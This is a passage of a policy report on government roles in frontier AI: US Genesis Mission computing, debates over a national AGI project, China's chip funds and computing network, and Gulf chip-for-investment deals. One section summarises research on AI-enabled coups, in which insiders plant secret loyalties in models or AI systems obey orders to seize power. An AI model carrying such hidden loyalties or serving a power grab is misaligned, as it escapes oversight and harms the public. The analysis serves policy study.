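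Private companies also supply the computers. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two systems. The larger, Solstice, is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Oak Ridge in Tennessee planned to open an AMD-based system, Lux, in 2026 and expects a larger one, Discovery, in 2028. An Energy Department official told Reuters in October 2025 that companies would provide the machines and capital for Oak Ridge, the department would host the machines, and both would share the computing power.

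In December 2025 the department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The government runs the platform but still needs the companies for chips and the most capable models.

The Genesis Mission order gave the Department of Energy 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The best-documented products so far are tools rather than discoveries. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, for example, is building a digital twin of its main fusion experiment, a computer model for testing changes before making them. Critics say the programme draws money from other research after earlier cuts and gave scientists only six weeks to write proposals. They also object that researchers must produce data that industry partners can use commercially. The mission gives the federal government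 computing power for science, but no control over the models that companies sell to the public.

### The case for a national project

Some people want the government to take over the development of frontier models or lead it directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction that this would happen in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to exceed human abilities within the decade and to determine which country had the strongest military. He argued that private companies could not protect their weights and research secrets from Chinese spies, and that such a powerful weapon should be under an elected government's chain of command. In his view, a secure lead over China would also give the United States time to slow down and make its systems safe.

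Aschenbrenner expected a government project to begin by 2027 or 2028, probably through defence contracts or a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the state. He did not think officials would have to confiscate the companies.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give those companies' supplies its highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the commission for offering little evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

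The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, takes a more cautious approach to public control. It would require developers to submit advanced models to an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would also have to give Congress options for controlling superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake, by contrast, is mainly about ownership and who receives the profits.

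### The case against one

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argue against merging American AI developers into a single project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A merger would end the race between those developers, but could make China race harder. It might improve security, but would also create a more tempting target for spies. Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. When several developers have similar models, customers can leave one that abuses its position, and competitors can expose its false claims. A single project would remove those checks and might put one small group far ahead of everyone else.

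Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar take the argument further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required the obedience of soldiers and officials, and some of them can refuse. AI systems doing the same work might not refuse. A leader could order that government AI systems be loyal to him personally, or an insider could give a model a secret loyalty that later versions inherit. A small group with exclusive access to the best models could also use them to plan a coup or develop weapons. The paper proposes safeguards that include independent audits and sharing access to advanced capabilities among several institutions.

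No one has carried out such a coup, and it would require more capable and obedient systems than any demonstrated so far. The argument also applies to private companies, because a chief executive could build a secret loyalty into a model as easily as a president could. The argument therefore supports having several developers and outside checks more than it supports private ownership.

The June order shows one benefit of competition. When Fable became unavailable, customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to OpenAI's. If there were only a single national project, a mistaken order or technical failure could leave everyone without a frontier model. A government that owned the only developer would also have more opportunity to punish critics, and a California court has already found that officials retaliated against Anthropic in the supply-chain dispute.

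Nationalisation would be expensive and legally difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the government would have to pay the owners fair compensation. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion in May 2026, close to a year of American defence spending.

Security is the best reason for greater government involvement, but it does not require a single owner. Congress could make every frontier developer meet strict standards for protecting its weights, and the NSA could test those defences. This would not resolve the harder problem Aschenbrenner raises of who should command a private system if it becomes a decisive weapon.

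### The Manhattan Project comparison

Congress funded the Manhattan Project in the 1940s, providing much of the money without knowing what it was for. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or around $35 billion in today's prices. The four largest builders of data centres together now spend that much in about two and a half weeks. Government money would add little to their budgets unless it were much larger than any federal AI programme so far.

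During the Second World War, DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plant, was the only customer for its plutonium, and could tell DuPont what to make. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, own their models and sell access to them to millions of people, so they can turn down a government contract and keep growing.

At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, most of them in construction and plant operation. General Leslie Groves of the US Army controlled the sites, and security officers decided who could enter. Frontier AI depends on a much smaller group of specialists, who work for private companies and can leave for a competitor. Many of them are foreign, as were some of the most important people in the Manhattan Project. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that built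 the first nuclear reactor in 1942. The government cleared him to work on it, whereas the June order shut foreign employees out of a model their company had made.

Knowledge of how to build frontier models is also harder to confine than knowledge of how to build the atomic bomb was. Scientists had published the discovery of nuclear fission before the war, but the United States kept the methods for producing bomb material and building a weapon inside a secret programme, though the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs to the Soviet Union. Many of the methods behind frontier models are already public, and Chinese companies publish the weights of capable ones. Most of what remains secret is stored on frontier developers' computers or known by their employees, which is why even the commission's Manhattan-style plan starts with contracts for those developers.

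## China's state-directed computing programme

The Chinese state owns the electricity grid, most of the power plants, the three main telecoms operators and the largest banks, and it holds shares in much of the chip industry. As an owner, it can often arrange what American officials have to negotiate for or order. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which buy much of China's AI computing and develop some of its best models, are private companies, and they often want chips other than those Beijing wants them to buy.

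### The national chip fund

The central government invests in chips mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014 and 204.2 billion in 2019. Its third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion at the time), slightly more than the first two combined. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in this round, with about 17%, and six state-owned banks together hold about a third.

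The Big Fund buys shares in companies that make chips, chipmaking machines and materials. According to *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026), the fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in June 2026. SMIC had bought out the minority owners of a Beijing subsidiary, including the fund, and paid them in its own shares. SMIC's largest shareholder is also a state-owned company.

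Smaller funds mix public and private money. CXMT, China's main producer of working memory, led a group that set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund in June 2026. A CXMT affiliate holds 30% of it, a Shanghai state fund 20% and a company linked to Alibaba 10.2%, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese chip firms launch $577M fund to boost tech race*. In July 2026, China Life, a state-owned insurer, was planning a chip fund of about $737 million, according to Feng (2026), in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*. Officials want this "patient" capital because a chip project can take many years to earn a return, longer than most venture investors will wait.

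### What Huawei, SMIC and the memory makers can produce

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C processors in 2026. Each has a total processing performance of roughly 12,500, so the planned output comes to about 7.5 billion. The Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved for China in six months had a combined performance of about 14 billion. The comparison leaves out Huawei's newer chips and those of its Chinese competitors, and Huawei's actual output may differ from its plan, but the gap explains why companies still wanted to import chips.

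Two bottlenecks limit Huawei's output. The first is manufacturing at SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines because the Dutch government has never licensed their export to China. SMIC prints its finest circuits with older machines that must expose the same layer several times, which is slower and causes more defects. The second is high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024, and Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled imports while CXMT learns to make the memory in volume.

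CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, acknowledges in its 2026 report on AI computing services (*智能算力服务研究报告*) that China still relies to varying degrees on Intel, AMD and Nvidia for high-end processors and AI training chips. It also identifies advanced manufacturing and chip-design software as weak points.

Beijing is also trying to replace foreign chipmaking equipment. Companies building new chip factories must show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, and the long-term goal is 100%, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. Revenue at Naura, the largest Chinese equipment supplier, rose 30% in the first half of 2025. The requirement probably contributed, as did American export controls, which gave factories a separate reason to buy Chinese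 machines.

### Permission to buy Nvidia chips

Chinese officials control purchases of Nvidia's H200 largely through private instructions to companies. When Trump allowed the sales in December 2025, officials held emergency meetings and considered requiring buyers to purchase a fixed number of domestic chips with each H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January they told companies to pause purchases, and then to buy only when "necessary", such as for a university laboratory.

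The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggests that officials did not define "necessary" so they could loosen the policy later. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure could not buy the chips at all. Reuters reported the same month that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s for three internet companies. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and without a published rule, even the companies may not have known which was right.

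By July officials had settled on a clearer policy, under which companies could apply for limited numbers of H200s to train models but were to favour Chinese processors for inference (running a finished model for its users). Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters article, reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 by November. James puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company.

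Reserving inference for domestic chips may matter more than the cap on imports. CAICT expects inference to grow from less than 30% of computing demand to more than 70%, which would leave Chinese chipmakers with most of the market even if every company trained its models on Nvidia's processors.

The rules are stricter for state-funded data centres. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new ones had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

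Prices in the unofficial market indicate how scarce the H200 has become. Early in the year, Nvidia planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an eight-chip server. The server's other components account for only part of the difference.

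ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, with a total list price of more than $35 billion. Renting Nvidia chips abroad has become harder because of the US licensing rule of November 2026 and because Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue must come from customers outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

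### Rare earths as counter-pressure

China can also restrict supplies that the United States needs, such as rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Some of these metals go into the strong magnets in hard drives, cooling fans, electric motors and missiles. The International Energy Agency estimates that China refined about 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and made 94% of the permanent magnets that use them.

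In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Some car factories abroad stopped production within weeks. When the US government agreed in July to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the concession was part of a deal over magnets.

China announced much broader controls on 9 October 2025. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export a product from one country to another if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the product's value. The rule resembled the American one that covers chips made in Taiwan with US technology. China would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

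Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce three weeks later. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licences, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Rare earths therefore gave Beijing some influence over American licensing. That influence will weaken as other countries build refineries and magnet factories, which takes years.

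### Computing in the western provinces

China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to industry ministry figures cited in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If the ministry counts calculations on 16-bit numbers, as it usually does for AI, the total equals the capacity of about 2.2 million Nvidia H200 chips. Chinese companies had asked to import 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips in six months, so they either wanted to more than double the country's capacity or asked for far more chips than they expected to get.

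Most figures on China's computing capacity come from ministries and state media, and outsiders can't check them. Wu Hequan, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, puts China's share of the world's computing capacity at 21% and the American share at 46%, according to Global Times' *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (2026).

The government has been trying since 2022 to move more of this capacity west. Under its East Data, West Computing programme, it chose eight regions as national computing hubs and ten sites within them for clusters of data centres. Demand is highest near the coast, where land and power are expensive. Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou have cheaper power, and the three northern regions also have a cool climate that reduces cooling costs.

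The eight hubs contained more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity by March 2026, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). The hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so the 80% figure is not the west's share. Inner Mongolia has about a seventh of the total. Langfang, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centres, which suggests that many operators still prefer to be near their customers.

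Distance from a data centre matters more for some computing tasks than for others. Data takes no more than 5 milliseconds to travel between Inner Mongolia and Beijing, which is fast enough for most chatbots. Model training and film rendering tolerate longer delays, so they suit distant data centres. Remote surgery needs an almost immediate response, and network managers give it priority.

### Registering, pricing and dispatching capacity

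The national computing network is meant to let a company in Shanghai use processors in Gansu without knowing where they are. First, a data centre operator registers its capacity. CAICT describes a standard identifier, similar to a web address, that records what kind of processors are available, where they are and how to reach them. Software then reports how busy the processors are. In January 2026 the industry ministry ordered automatic monitoring to cover all 31 mainland provinces and the main computing companies by the end of the year (Wang and Sun, 2026, *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*).

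Operators can then sell the capacity, often by the card-hour, meaning one processor used for one hour. The unit is convenient but crude, because an H200 does much more work in an hour than an older chip. Some services charge instead by the finished task or by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. A national marketplace lists more than 2,000 products from over 200 suppliers and has more than 10,000 business users, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

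In the last step, dispatch, scheduling software compares a job's urgency, budget and chip requirements with the available capacity and sends the job to a suitable data centre. The results return over the network.

The state monitors far more of this capacity than it can schedule. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research centre in Shenzhen, monitors about 1,370 exaflops, or 72% of the national total. At the end of 2025 the national platform could schedule only 110 of 1,590 exaflops, about 7%, according to data in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, expects the network to coordinate jobs within companies or between partners over the next five years. Scheduling jobs seamlessly across many suppliers could take one or two decades, according to Cheng's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

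An official plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, sets an earlier target of connecting most public computing by 2028. The two timetables are compatible, because connecting data centres is much easier than moving work between them. For example, the scheduler can't simply send a program written for Nvidia's CUDA software to an idle Huawei machine.

Some companies also doubt that a central scheduler would match jobs to machines well. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, called this matching a very complex problem in an interview (Yang, 2026, *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂*). In the same newspaper coverage, the computing executive Fang Lei argued that customers should combine capacity from different suppliers themselves, because they care most about the cost. He wanted the state to provide fast, cheap connections and leave the rest to competition.

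The evidence on how much capacity is in use is poor. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centres were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity. According to *织就算力一张网* (2026), the operator of a large node in Zhengzhou claims that dispatch raised use across its network from under 50% to full capacity. No independent source has confirmed this claim, and the operator sells the service.

### Electricity for data centres

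China has much less trouble supplying electricity to data centres than the United States does. Its National Energy Administration put total generating capacity at about 3,890 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from about 3,350 a year earlier. The increase of roughly 540 gigawatts is about ten times what the United States adds in a year.

Most of the new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum output. One project in Inner Mongolia connects 360 megawatts of wind and solar capacity directly to a computing cluster. It can deliver more than 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. That is an average of about 80 megawatts, less than a quarter of the maximum, so the cluster needs other power when there is too little wind or sun.

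Goldman Sachs estimated in 2025 that China would have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, more than three times what it expected all the world's data centres to need. Even if the forecast is right, some of that capacity may not be available around the clock, because a plant that is idle at noon may be needed in the evening. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 70.4% for utilities, but that figure covers heat, gas and water as well as electricity, so it can't be used to work out how much generating capacity is spare.

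The International Energy Agency estimated that China's data centres used roughly 100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That is about a quarter of the world total for data centres, but still only about 1% of the electricity China uses.

Power is cheaper in western China partly because of geography and partly because of policy. A China Mobile manager says data centres in Inner Mongolia pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and Shanghai. At those prices, a 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would save roughly 380 million to 410 million yuan, or about $60 million, by being in Inner Mongolia.

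Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia also cut electricity bills by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese chips, and only for those, the Financial Times reported in November 2025. Chinese chips reportedly needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. Even without the subsidy, a chip that uses 40% more electricity costs as much to run at 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour as an H20 does at 0.46 yuan, which is far below the price in the east. Cheap power therefore helps Chinese chipmakers sell less efficient processors.

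### State funds, bank loans and company spending

State funds provide only part of the money behind Chinese AI. In January 2025 the Big Fund's third round helped set up a separate AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. That month the state-owned Bank of China also promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan of finance over five years. Most of the bank's finance is credit that companies have to repay, so its value as a subsidy is much smaller.

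Cities and provinces offer their own incentives. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for the industry, including 50 million for vouchers that reduce what companies pay for computing, and has a separate 3 billion yuan investment fund, according to Lian (2026). At October's unofficial price, the annual budget would buy about 21 H200 servers. Zhang and Xu (2026) report that Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze, has invested 1.085 billion yuan from a 2 billion yuan fund that gives priority to power and computing projects. The city also subsidises computing and electricity.

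In its plan for 2026 to 2030, the industry ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) of investment in information infrastructure and 9,800 exaflops of AI computing by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The investment total covers five years and includes ordinary telecoms networks, yet it is less than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend in 2026 alone.

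Private companies pay for much of China's AI computing. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years, an average of about 127 billion a year. ByteDance reportedly planned about 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026. Tencent spent 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about 128 billion. Together these come to around 415 billion yuan ($62 billion) a year, less than a tenth of the four American companies' forecast. Tencent's spending rose by only 3% in 2025, below its target, because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

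Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. This widely quoted gap arises partly because the index counts money that investors put into private AI companies. It leaves out much of what government funds invest, as well as bank loans, city subsidies, telecoms operators' data centres and what Alibaba or Tencent spends from its own earnings.

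Adding the state money would narrow the gap but not close it. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) finds that government funds for Chinese start-ups put about $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Even if they now invested three times as much, China's total would be about $35 billion, an eighth of the American figure. The index also leaves out the much larger sums that American companies spend from their own money on building data centres.

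### Influence over developers

A Chinese developer generally has to register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. The regulator had accepted 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer tests its model with at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of prohibited questions, many of them political, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The rules give the state a power over public models that no American agency has, but they matter less for models that companies use only internally.

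The state can also influence a company from inside. Large private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have Communist Party committees, which organise party members and pass on official priorities but don't normally run the business. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Other state investors have taken similar stakes in units of Alibaba and Tencent. These small holdings, known as golden shares, mostly concern media and content. A 1% stake with a board seat can give the state more influence over a company than the US government has through its stake of almost 10% in Intel.

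Chinese officials have tried to keep people and technology in China. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. In January 2026 the Chinese government was reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents, because it feared losing expertise. Manus had already moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, which made Western investment easier.

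The Chinese armed forces buy from private companies too. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts reported no state ownership. Some military purchasing notices name DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the armed forces can use them without the company's agreement, and DeepSeek has no equivalent of Anthropic's power to withhold a new version.

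Official pressure has had limited effect on DeepSeek's choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to train a new model on Huawei processors, but the training kept failing even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia, where they could rent Nvidia processors. Companies have followed official guidance on model outputs more closely than guidance on chips, probably because Chinese chips were slower and less reliable for training.

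### Does central direction work better?

China has built computing capacity very quickly. The market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast that the country's intelligent computing power would grow 87.9% in 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. In August the energy company Envision began operating the first part of a campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. A developer in Ohio, by contrast, could face a long wait for a grid connection.

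Much of the computing capacity that local governments built was the wrong kind. More than 500 data-centre projects were announced in 2023 and 2024, and Chinese media reported that up to 80% of the new computing resources were unused, according to MIT Technology Review. Many sites had a mixture of chips that couldn't work together on a large model, or were too far from customers. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published by an Australian research institute in The Strategist, attributes these problems to speculative building and competition between local governments.

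Xi Jinping made the same criticism in July 2025, when he asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Central government targets helped create the problem. Local officials also gain from visible projects that bring investment and promotion, while state banks and funds bear much of the loss. The planning agency has since restricted small local projects and asked developers of new data centres to show that they have power contracts and enough expected use.

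Data centres can sit idle while companies are short of chips. Chinese users and companies were processing more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as in early 2024, yet Tencent was still short of chips. A company that needs thousands of fast, connected chips can't replace them with a few hundred older ones in each of 20 cities. Some unused sites may become useful as demand grows for inference, which needs less coordination between processors.

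Private companies can overbuild too. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, warned that the industry had not fully thought through how it would use its new AI data centres and that some capacity could stay idle, according to Tom's Hardware. He was talking about the worldwide boom, including American spending. His warning is somewhat more credible because SMIC, as a chipmaker, benefits from the construction.

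The chip funds also have a mixed record. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip factory with strong local government support and a planned investment of 128 billion yuan, collapsed in 2020 without making chips commercially. In 2022 investigators detained the Big Fund's president and several managers in a corruption inquiry. Zhao Weiguo, the former head of the fund-backed company Tsinghua Unigroup, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in 2025. But Unigroup created Yangtze Memory, now one of the few companies outside South Korea, Japan and the United States that can make advanced flash memory.

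Beraja and colleagues found that government funds backed AI companies with weaker early results than those private investors chose, but that these companies later grew about as fast. Private investors often invested in companies after the government did. This suggests that officials can find good companies that the market has missed, though the study compares funded companies and can't show how the same money would have performed elsewhere.

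Central direction has worked best for electricity, where engineers know how to build what planners order and a surplus remains useful for decades. It has worked less well for data centres, whose chips lose much of their value within a few years. In chips, the state has kept companies such as SMIC investing through years of foreign restrictions, which private shareholders might not have tolerated, but this funding has not yet produced a replacement for ASML's machines. DeepSeek, the company that did most to convince the world that China could compete in AI, grew out of a private hedge fund that paid for its early models itself.

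## Gulf states: energy and capital in exchange for chips

China is trying to replace American AI chips, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want to import more of them. In return they offer electricity, land, state money and political support.

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in exchange for Nvidia chips and other US technology, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. It has also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is about two and a half times its annual GDP, so the pledge is better understood as a goal than as a spending plan.

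American companies wanted the deal too. In *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency WAM, OpenAI's regional policy lead says the company began talks with Emirati officials in 2023 to find enough chips and energy to meet demand.

### Stargate UAE

The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) explains that the UAE-US AI Campus is a planned 5-gigawatt development near Abu Dhabi and that Stargate UAE is its 1-gigawatt first phase. Press accounts often confuse the two. The rest of the campus is still only planned.

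G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is constructing the buildings and will hand over capacity to customers. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the computing cluster inside, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*.

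The first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026. In August, Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* calls this part almost finished and quotes an executive at a state AI company saying work never stopped during the war with Iran. But in late October The National reported that it was unclear how far construction had progressed, and none of the capacity was yet known to be running.

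Those 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 of them draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would run roughly 1,400 servers. The full gigawatt could power about 500,000 chips. A preliminary US-UAE deal in 2025 would have let the UAE import that many Nvidia chips each year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies.

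The project's cost is less clear. The UAE's AI minister gave a figure of more than $30 billion in January 2026. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applied it to all 5 gigawatts, while Reuters applied $30 billion to the first gigawatt. Reuters' version is more plausible, because $30 billion for the whole campus would leave $6 billion a gigawatt for buildings, cooling and half a million chips.

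Stargate UAE will also need a lot of new electricity. The UAE used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres used only 3. At full load, Stargate UAE would use almost three times that much each year, and the full campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of current national consumption.

State-backed companies are building plants to meet this demand. A $6.1 billion project will combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 gigawatt around the clock from 2027. Another is a 1-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres. The UAE's advantage is partly that state-backed bodies plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together, whereas an American developer has to negotiate with a utility and wait for its studies.

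### What the American licence requires

In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let some organisations in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who qualifies:

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
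| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, the state-backed AI investor | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Licence needed, unless BIS approves the company by name |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. For example, ADNOC, the state oil company, would need a licence to import its own AI chips, but it can use OpenAI's models, as it agreed to in November. The rule sets no annual quota, so an approved company can import as many chips as it can buy.

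National Law Review explains that the rule widens exceptions for named recipients and leaves the underlying controls in place. Some press accounts had wrongly said that the rule made advanced technology licence-free for the whole country. Approved companies must still obey American limits on users, including the November rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The same rule kept the licence requirement for the UAE and its exception for approved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

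To keep the approval BIS gave G42, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a requirement and did not know whether incorporating in an American state would satisfy it or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake.

The condition that G42 become American appears only in the rule's introduction. Under the binding text, the approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 could reorganise itself and still depend on a decision by BIS. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly US-owned, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times. The UAE would then keep its supply of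 chips but give up control of the company it created to make the country an AI power.

No other Middle Eastern state, including Saudi Arabia, has the UAE's exemption, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, which set it up in May 2025. Humain plans up to 500 megawatts of data centres with Nvidia over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

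In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s to each of Humain and G42. Based on TrendForce's estimate of power use, Humain's planned 500 megawatts would run about 257,000 GB300s, so the approval covered about a seventh of its plan. Washington can decide how quickly Humain grows each time the company asks for more chips.

### What the Gulf funds own

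Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 to invest in AI, with Tahnoon as chairman. MGX has raised $49 billion for an AI fund and wants more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. That one fund is larger than all the equity deals the US government has announced since January 2025, though part of the money comes from investors outside Abu Dhabi.

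The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, has also invested in American developers and data centres. The main known Gulf investments include:

| Investor | Investment | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | Part of a $6.6 billion round |
| MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | December 2024 | Part of a $6 billion round |
| MGX | Stargate in the US | January 2025 | About $7 billion planned |
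| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | Part of a $13 billion round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Data-centre venture with Blue Owl | 2025 | More than $3 billion |
| MGX | Aligned Data Centers | October 2025 | Part of a $40 billion purchase |
| MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | February 2026 | Part of a $30 billion round |
| Humain | xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion |

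Most of these amounts are totals for whole funding rounds, and the Gulf funds paid much less. Humain's xAI shares became SpaceX shares when the two companies merged.

The companies have disclosed little about the voting rights or access to information that came with these investments. One exception is an earlier purchase in March 2024, when a company owned by Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Foreign investors have a reason to avoid board seats and access to technical information, because either can trigger an American national security review.

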